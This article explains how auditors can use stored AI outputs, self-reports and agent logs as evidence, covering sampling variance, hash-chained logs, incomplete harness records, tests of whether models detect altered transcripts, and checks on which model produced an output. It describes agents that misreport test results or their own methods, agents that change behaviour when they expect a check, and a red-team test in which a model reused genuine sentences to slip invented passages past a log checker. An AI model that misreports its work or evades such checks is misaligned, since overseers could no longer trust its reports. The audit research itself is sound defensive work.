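# Recorded answers and self-reports of AI models as audit evidence

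## Records, self-reports and what an audit asks of them

In an AI audit, a qualified party checks claims about an AI system, or the organization that runs it, against evidence. Much of this evidence is stored text: a language model's answers, the reasoning it wrote out while working, its statements about itself, and logs of what AI agents did. Agents are models that act through software tools, for example by running commands or sending email. An auditor who can still access the model will normally also test it with new inputs. If the developer has withdrawn or changed the model, or will not give outsiders access, the auditor has only the stored text, which is enough to check some claims well but others barely at all.

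### Claims, criteria and evidence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide audit work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organization. A claim like "our agent is safe" is too vague to verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it (and who writes each one), and the rule for deciding.

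In Zhao's worked example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To let an auditor check the claim, Zhao narrows it to every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy that requires prior approval naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The policy supplies the criterion, or the standard for judging each email, and the mail and approval logs supply the evidence. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or, when a record needed to decide is missing, "undecidable".

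Audit evidence must be relevant, meaning that it bears on the claim at hand, and reliable, meaning that the auditor has grounds to trust it. Financial auditors use the same two criteria, and under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US auditing standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence can meet one criterion but not the other. An agent's own explanation of a mistake is highly relevant to why the mistake happened but may be unreliable, and a well-protected server log may be trustworthy but irrelevant to the claim. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer while the pages in front of them change, distinguishes what different records can establish. A server's access log can establish that the server returned a certain value, but showing that the value reached the agent takes a separate delivery record, and even that record doesn't show whether the model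 used it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes asking which property a log supports, by which mechanism, under which assumptions about trust and against which threat, which is more useful than asking whether the log is trustworthy in general.

### An answer is one draw

A language model writes its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

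P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text as input. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that at temperature zero the software should, in theory, always pick the most likely token. Above zero, the same input can lead to different answers, so a stored answer is one draw from a distribution. If an agent mentions a failed test in nine runs out of ten, a single transcript may come from the run that omits it, and an auditor could not tell from that transcript alone that the omission was unusual.

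The distribution of possible answers depends on the whole input. An agent's input consists of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the output of every tool the agent has used, and any notes the software carried over from earlier sessions. The user's question may be a small part of this input. If an answer is stored without the rest of the input, the auditor cannot tell which distribution it was drawn from.

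Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove chance from a model's answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests together in batches, and because computer arithmetic has finite precision, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of a score. The computation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request lands in. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite changed by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the shifts in token probabilities and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Auditors should therefore least expect to reproduce an answer that depended on a choice between tokens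 with nearly equal probabilities.

### What the stored text consists of

A record is anything stored about what an AI system received, produced or did. A transcript is the record of one run or conversation, in order, including the tool calls and their outputs. The harness is the software that runs an agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record.

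Some records hold much more than others. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research platform that stores the system prompt, the full context assembled before each model call, the exact request sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to workspace files. It also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. An auditor with this record can look up what the harness sent to the model at each step, which they would have to guess from a plain chat log.

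A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the part of a transcript that a model writes while working towards an answer. A self-report is a model's statement about its own actions, reasons, tendencies or inner states. An accurate record can contain a false self-report, because the harness can copy a false statement exactly. The auditor therefore has to judge separately the reliability of the copy and of what the model wrote.

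*ASPIRE* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems from data and writes up how it built them. The researchers compared 30 of these write-ups by hand with the execution logs. None contained an undisclosed discrepancy about parameter types, but nine misreported where the model's structure had come from. The write-ups were better on methods and results than on the reasoning and the order of decisions. Thirty write-ups from one platform cannot establish a general error rate, but they show that a single self-report can be right about one matter and wrong about another. The researchers could tell only because they had the logs.

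### Asking again

Re-querying a model means giving it new inputs that change one condition at a time, such as the same task without the deadline or with a longer error message. Replaying means running the same model again on the identical recorded input. Replay gives more samples from the same distribution, so it can show how often an answer recurs under the recorded conditions. Finding out which of those conditions mattered usually requires re-querying.

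Both need the original model, not a successor. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran agents on logged inputs with the logged random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). The original model reproduced every logged episode, while a new model reproduced none of 99. The researchers ran openly available models on their own servers, so they could hold everything fixed, which few auditors of commercial systems can do.

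An auditor can also repeat the tool calls without the model. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions with a simulator, the researchers rebuilt the agents' input files from the logs and ran the simulator again. Of 5,009 runs, 4,971 produced a report identical to the stored one, and the other 38 differed only in the order of lines. This method works long after the model is no longer available, provided that somebody kept the program and its inputs.

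The literature on AI audits has mostly assumed that the auditor can query the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out the vocabulary that later proposals build on. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole system, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. When the paper appeared, the known voluntary audits of leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on black-box access, which the paper argued was not enough.

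An auditor who has only records can do less than one who can query the model. Stored transcripts come closest to outside-the-box access, and Casper and colleagues list no test that requires querying the model as possible with that access alone. More recent schemes include query access even at their lowest level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the lowest of which is black-box access with minimal information. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first includes access to several versions of the model, and the second supplements this with samples of training and testing logs.

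A re-query can fail for ordinary reasons. The developer may have withdrawn or restricted the weights. Outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face had this problem with a withdrawn OpenAI model. A company may also retire a model to free capacity for newer ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists researchers' loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, and to interviewing each model when it is deprecated and keeping the result. The interview is a stored self-report from a model that outsiders can generally no longer question. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that it stayed accessible after its retirement in January 2026. A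 provider may also release a new version under the old name, so the auditor re-queries a different model without knowing it.

Access may also depend on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Readers of the results often cannot tell how much access the evaluators had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how fully they disclosed the evaluators' access and resources. The average was 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information).

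Even if auditors have the model, the environment of the original run may no longer exist, because websites and databases change and other agents leave files behind. Zhao and colleagues had one agent take over a workspace from another. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs after the real handover, but in 17.8% when tested from a clean start. Restoring the workspace as the first agent had left it brought the rate back to about 12%. Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000.

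### "All 48 tests pass"

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its billing software, and the log of the agent's work ends with the line "all 48 tests pass". A month later, customers receive wrong invoices. An auditor has the log but cannot query the model. The auditor could use the line in reaching four conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

"The tests passed" is a self-report that states a conclusion about an event. The transcript may also contain the output of the program that ran the tests, which is better evidence. But that output is still the harness's copy, and a failing test reported as passing is one of the alterations that Dai and colleagues planted in records to see whether readers would notice. If the company kept the code as it stood at the end of the run, the auditor can run the 48 tests again without relying on the self-report or the transcript. A pass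 would confirm the agent's claim but would not show that the billing software works, because the tests may not have checked the invoices.

*The agent usually reports results truthfully.* This conclusion is about a rate, so a single run provides almost no evidence for it. The auditor needs many runs whose true outcomes are known, and needs to know how those runs were selected. Transcripts that the company selected because customers complained will give a different rate from a random sample. The auditor must also specify which jobs "usually" covers, such as this company's jobs or all coding jobs, and whether the instructions include a deadline.

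The statement that an agent wrote a line because its instructions demanded a success message is a causal conclusion, which compares what happened with what would have happened under other instructions. The agent might instead have written the line because the tests had passed, because the harness cut off the part of a long output that contained the failures, or because training had rewarded cheerful endings. One transcript can fit all of these explanations. More transcripts of the same kind will not separate them either, even if they show precisely how often the agent writes such a line. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes internal validity (whether the factor under study caused the difference) from external validity (where else the finding holds), and evidence for one does not establish the other.

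The claim that the agent knew the line "all 48 tests pass" was false concerns an inner state. The auditor can sometimes reject this claim easily, because if the tests did pass, there was no falsehood to know about. If they failed and the failure message was in the model's input, the auditor has shown that the information was available, but not that the agent knew the line was false. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines as whether an evaluation truly measures the property it is meant to measure. Part of the definition is that the measure must distinguish the property from closely related ones. Here, the auditor would need a measure that gives different results for a lie and a mistake, and the line itself is the same in both cases.

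### The skeptical argument

There is a general argument that an auditor in this position should conclude very little:

1. Audit conclusions concern behavior beyond the recorded conditions.
2. A record shows only the recorded conditions.
3. Moving from one to the other takes new variation, which means a re-query, or a link between record and behavior that someone validated earlier.

So a record alone cannot support the conclusion.

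The first premise fails for claims about a finished event, such as whether the 48 tests passed that afternoon. The second is weaker than it looks when the file holds many runs whose conditions happened to differ, because the file then already contains some of the variation. The third fails when the record is used to refute a claim, since one authentic exception within the recorded conditions is enough to contradict the claim that the agent always reports its results truthfully.

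Zhao proves a related result formally. In two possible worlds, an agent's log lists the same two emails, each with a valid approval. In the second world, the agent also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log. Because the logs are identical, a rule that reads only the log and never errs cannot return "supported" or "contradicted" for the claim that every email was approved. Either verdict would be wrong in one of the worlds, so the rule must return "undecidable". A mail gateway under someone else's control would have recorded the third email and shown which world was the real one. The proof also explains why the third premise is asymmetric. Supporting a claim about every email requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, while contradicting it requires one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals with no entry for that email.

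Most of the dispute is about what counts as a validated link. Suppose that before the billing job someone had run this model on a thousand similar repairs, compared its closing line with the true test results and found that they matched in 990. An auditor could then apply that figure to the new log, as long as the new job resembles the old ones in the relevant respects. Such links can fail. According to Zhao and colleagues, logs bear on a modified system only if the declared modification is the only change and the agent does not anticipate it. When they told agents in the prompt about a new approval check, the agents abandoned more tasks than predicted from the earlier logs.

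Zhao's rule must never be wrong, which is a severe standard. Auditors who can live with a stated risk of error may reason in degrees instead, and the tool for that is the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the auditor calculates them before and after considering the evidence. Suppose tests pass at the end of 80% of such jobs, which makes the prior odds 4 to 1, and the agent writes "all 48 tests pass" in 95% of runs where they pass and 19% of runs where they don't. The ratio of 95% to 19% is 5, so the agent's statement raises the odds to 20 to 1 and the probability that the tests passed from 80% to about 95%. If the agent also wrote that line in 95% of its failing runs, the ratio would be 1 and the line would not change the odds.

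The skeptic is asking for the 19%, which describes how this agent behaves when tests fail. Rereading one log can't provide that figure; someone must have observed the agent in runs where the true result was known. Further statements from the same agent add little evidence. If it repeats the line in a summary for the customer, and would have done so whether or not the tests had passed, the second statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 20 to 1.

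## Who wrote the record, and whether it is complete and true

The odds for the billing job were based on the assumption that the agent really wrote "all 48 tests pass" and that the log left out nothing that mattered. Before relying on a log in this way, an auditor has to consider three properties. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. It is complete if it includes everything in scope that happened, and true if the events it describes happened as described.

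A record can be unaltered, complete or true without being all three. Suppose the coding agent ran its tests twice, and three tests failed the first time but all 48 passed the second time. A log that holds only the second run is unaltered, and every entry in it is true, but it is incomplete. If the log holds both runs but the harness wrote "passed" for the first one, the log is unaltered and complete, but it is false. If an employee later corrects that entry, the log is complete and true, but it has been altered.

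Financial auditors have long tested some of these properties separately. Zhao uses the distinction in ISA 315, an international auditing standard, between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event is on record). An auditor tests occurrence by starting from a log entry and looking for evidence of the event elsewhere, and tests completeness by starting from the other evidence and looking for the entry. In Zhao's email example, the agent's log lists one email and identifies the approval for it. The authorization server logged that approval, for the same recipient and attachment, at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. These three records have different writers and agree, so the auditor can accept that a person approved this email. To find emails missing from the agent's log, the auditor has to start from the gateway's delivery records.

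Completeness also depends on the point in the run at which the harness records events. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) studied an agent that looks for the causes of faults in Linux systems, and found that a run log contains what a tool delivered, which may be less than what the tool produced. The harness cut long results at a fixed point in the text, and a third of all tool results were lost before they reached the model. One list of containers (isolated software environments) reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list next to it arrived in 99.3%. An auditor who reran the tool and saw the first list in its output might conclude that the model had ignored it, when in most cases the model never received it. A harness may also fail to carry out a command that the model requested, and the agent's transcript may not show this, according to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon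 Terminal Agents* (2026). The researchers added a monitor inside the harness that records its function calls, return values and errors.

### What a hash chain proves

The usual way to protect the integrity of a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing one character of the text gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest under SHA-256, a common hash function. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it:

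h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1}, i, entry_i)

Here i is the entry's number and h_0 is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions an agent may take, stores the number, the previous digest and the new digest in each row of its log.

Suppose row 2 of a log reads "3 tests failed" and someone changes it to "0 tests failed". A verifier recomputes the digest of row 2 and finds that it differs from the stored one. If the editor has replaced the stored digest too, it no longer matches the copy of row 2's old digest in row 3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute the digest of every later row, which changes the last digest, called the head. Anyone who kept a copy of the original head can then see that the log has changed. The verifier in aiAuthZ checks the chain from the start and reports the first break, which may be a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous digest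 or a row that doesn't match its own digest.

The copy of the head has to be kept where someone who edits the log can't reach it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a safety-screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, has a hash-chained log, but in the current release the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. That administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining rows still form a valid chain. A verifier can't distinguish a 100-row log that has lost its last 20 rows from one that always had 80. BioFirewall can therefore check a log against a head and an entry count that someone has kept elsewhere. It can also compute the chain with a secret key, which exposes changes by anyone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key.

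Even a chain with an outside copy of its head protects an entry only after the harness writes it. The designers of such systems usually acknowledge this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, and *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that the software records events honestly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a digest alone doesn't prove who wrote something, whether they were authorized to, or whether it is correct.

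Hearsay, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, shows that a hash chain can verify even when the record is false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then modified aider to write false records during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, stating that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

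Hash chains are still useful to an auditor. A company often has no reason to falsify a log until a customer complains, and by then an outside party may already hold the head of the chain (the hash of its latest entry). If the chain still matches that hash, the auditor can rule out edits made after the complaint.

### Records in sixteen agent frameworks

Dai and colleagues also searched the sixteen frameworks they examined for a stronger protection, a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log that the software only adds to, one of them with a checksum that the software computed itself. Language models did most of this audit. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's source code three times and had to cite a file and line for every verdict, and DeepSeek V4 Pro then repeated the exercise.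 The two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and neither found a record that met the standard. Two people rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just below the 80% minimum that the researchers had set, so the researchers base no claims on those properties. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs of the unmodified software, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they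 shared a reply with other calls, and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained.

The record omits the refused calls. This doesn't affect an audit of what the agent changed, because those calls never ran, but it is a serious gap in an audit of what the agent tried to do. For example, the record would not show an attempt to delete a customer's files if that call had arrived in the same reply as another.

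Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent. A record with a missing call looks as orderly as a complete one, so an auditor may not notice the gap.

### What a reader can get from a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still judge which parts of a record to trust. They had five harnesses work on fourteen software faults. Eight were re-creations of failures in real products, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs in open-source software. Each harness tried each task twice, for up to seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, which gave 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses again with GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs.

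Three models then read the records, one at a time. Each reader also received two items that the benchmark itself had generated: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes to the code at the end. It had to identify the steps the agent had taken, the fault, whether the agent had fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. It also had to quote the passages it relied on and label each with the kind of evidence it was.

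A program traced every quotation to its writer. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words. In one record, a tool's output lists a test file as unchanged, and the agent's next message says that all checks pass. Of these, only a quotation from the tool's output counts as corroborated. Five human annotators checked 100 of the program's decisions and agreed with 82.

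| Reader | Runs in which it named the fault | Quotations corroborated, as measured | Quotations corroborated, by its own account | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 46 points |

The records were clearly informative, since no reader could name the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. But every reader overestimated its evidence. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's overstatement on them would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. Depending on the reader, 4% to 15% of quotations did not appear anywhere in the material.

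The measured shares are on the high side because they include tool output that the harness had copied into its own record. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from text written outside the harness, all of it from the benchmark's two items. The share is low partly because the design gave readers nothing else from outside. Readers could therefore establish what the fault had been and how the code had changed, but they had only the harness's account of what happened in between.

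An auditor who uses a model to summarize logs should therefore check the quotations. "The log confirms that the tests passed" may refer to the test program's output or to the agent's closing line, and these models often failed to distinguish the two.

### Detecting an altered record

To test whether readers could detect alterations, Dai and colleagues made an altered copy of each of 115 records. A script removed a passage, rewrote one, or added one describing something that never happened. The researchers improved the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then judged originals and copies in separate sessions. Twenty human volunteers did the same. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

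The likelihood ratio applies to a reader's flag as it did to the agent's line about the tests. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone has altered a record, which is odds of 1 to 9. Claude flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean originals, a likelihood ratio of 9.8. After a flag, the odds are 9.8 to 9, or a probability of about 52%. If Claude does not flag the record, the ratio is 51% to 95%, or 0.54, and the probability falls only to about 5.6%. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for the other readers.

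| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Chance of alteration after a flag | Chance of alteration without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 18% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 29% | 7.2% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records, so its flags are weak evidence. Claude's flags are the most informative, but with a 52% chance that a flagged record was altered, they would justify a closer look, not an accusation. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 115 pairs. It would be 29% if both of Claude's rates were at the unfavorable ends of their 95% confidence intervals, and 73% if both were at the favorable ends.

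These rates apply to one kind of forgery. The researchers had tuned the script against Claude, and DeepSeek could still tell the copies apart in 61% of pairs, slightly better than chance, when it saw them side by side. A more skilled forger would presumably leave fewer traces. The size of the change made little difference to Claude's detection rate, which stayed between 44% and 53% from the smallest quarter of alterations to the largest.

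Claude and DeepSeek noticed invented passages more often than missing ones. Claude detected 66% of the additions and 39% of the omissions, and DeepSeek 80% and 22%. The results were similar for the aider runs that the researchers had falsified as they happened. When asked directly whether each record was a faithful account, Claude rejected all 14 with the invented sentence about passing tests, but only 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, so its verdicts on omissions were hardly better than guesses. The question also mattered, because when Claude had earlier been asked what happened in the runs, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 records that contained it.

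### A second writer

An auditor needs a second account of the same run to find what a record leaves out. Dai and colleagues obtained one by recording steps that a harness cannot avoid. A harness has to call the model, so they routed all model traffic through a proxy, a relay program that stored every request and reply. It also has to start programs and change files, so the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent worked) logged every program start and file change. They stored both sets of entries in a ledger that the harness could not write to. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its head. A small program also copied the harness's record as it was being written, which would expose any later edits.

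A program compares the two by splitting the record into units, such as one piece of agent text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output, and looking for exact matches in the ledger. It checks in both directions, like the audit tests for occurrence and completeness. The harness omitted any unit that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any unit that appears only in the record. In the falsified aider runs, for example, the record ended with the sentence about passing tests, but the ledger had nothing after the model's last reply.

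Some mismatches have innocent causes, because harnesses add text that they never send to the model. SWE-agent and two other harnesses also often end a run without returning the last tool output to the model. The program therefore needs a list of exemptions, and its false-alarm rate depends heavily on that list.

The fairest test used the GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers had fixed all the rules and exemptions before those runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or changed text in any of the 84 clean records, and it correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers compared clean records from these and earlier runs with the ledger of a different task, and the program raised findings on all 199.

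Later runs with the two remaining harnesses, under the same rules, detected 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. The original scoring script had missed five of the 52, all omissions, because it could not decode one harness's files.

The results on an earlier set of records, from the DeepSeek runs, were less clear. The program found 109 of 115 alterations, but the researchers had written some of the exemptions after seeing these records. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions named beforehand, and one when it used the full list.

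On this set the program found 66 of the 71 invented or changed passages. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a record contains such a passage, a flag raises it to about 24% with the shorter list of exemptions and about 92% with the full list. The auditor can't claim the 92% figure for a new harness without first testing the exemptions on records that weren't used to write them. The GPT-5.5 runs did this for three harnesses and produced no false alarms in 84 records, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

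A mismatch also does not show who caused it or why. SWE-agent's dropped calls and a deliberate deletion look the same in the comparison. To tell them apart, the auditor has to read the harness's code or ask its operator.

### Lies that reach both accounts

A harness could defeat the proxy by sending the model the same false result that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that did this. When a test failed, it replaced the output with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The proxy stored the false result because it recorded what the harness sent to the model. The sandbox's log exposed the substitution because it contained the test program's exit code, a number returned when a program ends that indicates whether it failed. The harness replaced a failing result in 11 runs, and the exit code exposed all 11, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

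The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one invention to each of 100 records without the program detecting it. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the run succeeded, because the program checked only whether the text had occurred. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry account for only one passage, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

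The operator of the sandbox can still rewrite the ledger. The only protection against this is a copy held by someone else, and model providers may have one. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider returned its stored copies of all 708 model calls, and they were identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses that the researchers added later, it returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. The provider's copies contain only the traffic with the model, so they don't confirm the sandbox's log of programs and files.

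Keeping a second account requires few resources. The ledger needed about 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers used, and the proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond.

It remains uncertain how far the results extend. They come from a preprint in which one team operated the sandbox, made the alterations and wrote the detection rules. The tasks were short coding jobs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy, so those runs don't show how well the method works for an agent that sends emails or changes data on other companies' servers.

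Even inside the sandbox, some things were missing from both accounts. If a harness changes the final tool output and never sends it to the model, the ledger has only the exit code of the program that produced it. The one rewritten passage that the checking program missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was of this kind. The checking program also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. For actions outside the sandbox, the auditor needs another record, made at a point that every such action has to pass through, such as the gateway's delivery log in Zhao's example. Zhao notes that even this record cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

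### Declared scope

A record with no altered or invented entries can still mislead if it covers less than the reader assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that a program that stops reading a file partway through can still compute a correct digest, sign it and have an outsider witness it. The digest is then good evidence only about the part of the file the program read.

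The figures come from Certisyn, a company that provides verification services and keeps a register of digests for 3,413 public web addresses, which it had observed 4,734 times in total. The company excluded 82 of them because its program might not have read the whole page. In 74 cases the program had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. The other eight were compressed files that the program had cut off and that then expanded beyond the limit. If the text after the cut-off changed, the digest would stay the same, and a verifier would find nothing wrong.

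The register also shows why auditors shouldn't rely on a file's length instead of its digest. Of 298 pages whose digest changed between two observations, 294 kept the same number of bytes, so comparing lengths would have missed nearly every change. Certisyn measured its own system, and Ghanem and Al-Bander report the numbers secondhand. The figures also come from web pages rather than agent transcripts, so they show that the problem occurs in practice, but they don't measure how common it is in records of AI systems.

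Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt a remedy from Certisyn, which is to attach a statement of scope to each record on which a conclusion depends. The statement covers whether the observation finished, which population the record was drawn from, and what was left out and why. For the billing log, the company might state that the harness stored every tool call between 2 and 3 p.m., cut each output at 8,000 characters, and did not keep replies that it refused. An auditor would then know that a failed test could be in the missing part of a long output. If a record has no such statement, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow it to support conclusions only about the part that was observed, however well protected the record is.

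The statement of scope needs checking too, because whoever wrote the record usually wrote it as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a third party start from the stated population and work out the exclusions again. A company can also declare only the gaps it knows about. Users of SWE-agent could have learned of the refused replies by reading its source code, but Dai and colleagues noticed them only when they compared untouched records with the ledger.

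## Whether the named model produced the recorded output

Even a complete and accurate log of the billing job would not show which model wrote "all 48 tests pass". The harness copied the model name in the log from its own settings or from the provider's reply, so the name is only a claim by whoever ran the model. The auditor needs that claim to be true, because the agent's results on earlier repairs are weak evidence about this log unless the same model did both jobs.

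*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a provider might run something else under the advertised name. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and so are quantized ones, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. A provider may also send requests to another variant when the requested one is overloaded.

Some published results may also concern a different model from the one named because the requests went through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell access to commercial models without documenting where they send the requests. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to specially written prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical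 exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity, so these figures don't describe the whole market.

Even the right weights can give different output if the provider changes the settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalize repeated words and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of this. Software faults can also change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor should therefore specify what the model name covers, including the numerical precision of the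 weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

### Names and stored copies

The easiest check is to compare the model name in the log with the names in the harness's settings, the provider's replies and the bill. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the name is right, because all four may come from the same label.

The provider's copies of the calls are better evidence. In the GPT-5.5 runs of Dai and colleagues, they matched the outside ledger byte for byte. An auditor can use such copies to detect a harness that changed the model name or the text, but not a provider that ran a cheaper model, because the provider wrote the copies.

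A transcript may also contain the model's answer about what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to several open models 500 times each. The answers identified at most the model's family and developer, and those on technical details such as size or quantization were correct less than 5% of the time. When the system prompt stated that the model was Meta's LLaMA, the answers usually repeated that claim, regardless of who had built the model.

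### Comparing samples from two sources

If the auditor can still query the provider and also has a trusted copy of the model, statistics can show whether the two behave alike. The standard early method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends both sources the same prompts several times and counts, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources should agree as often as answers from the same source. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference:

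D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over pairs. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. Because samples vary, the auditor also calculates D many times for pairs of samples from the trusted copy, and flags the provider only if the provider's D is larger than 95% of those values.

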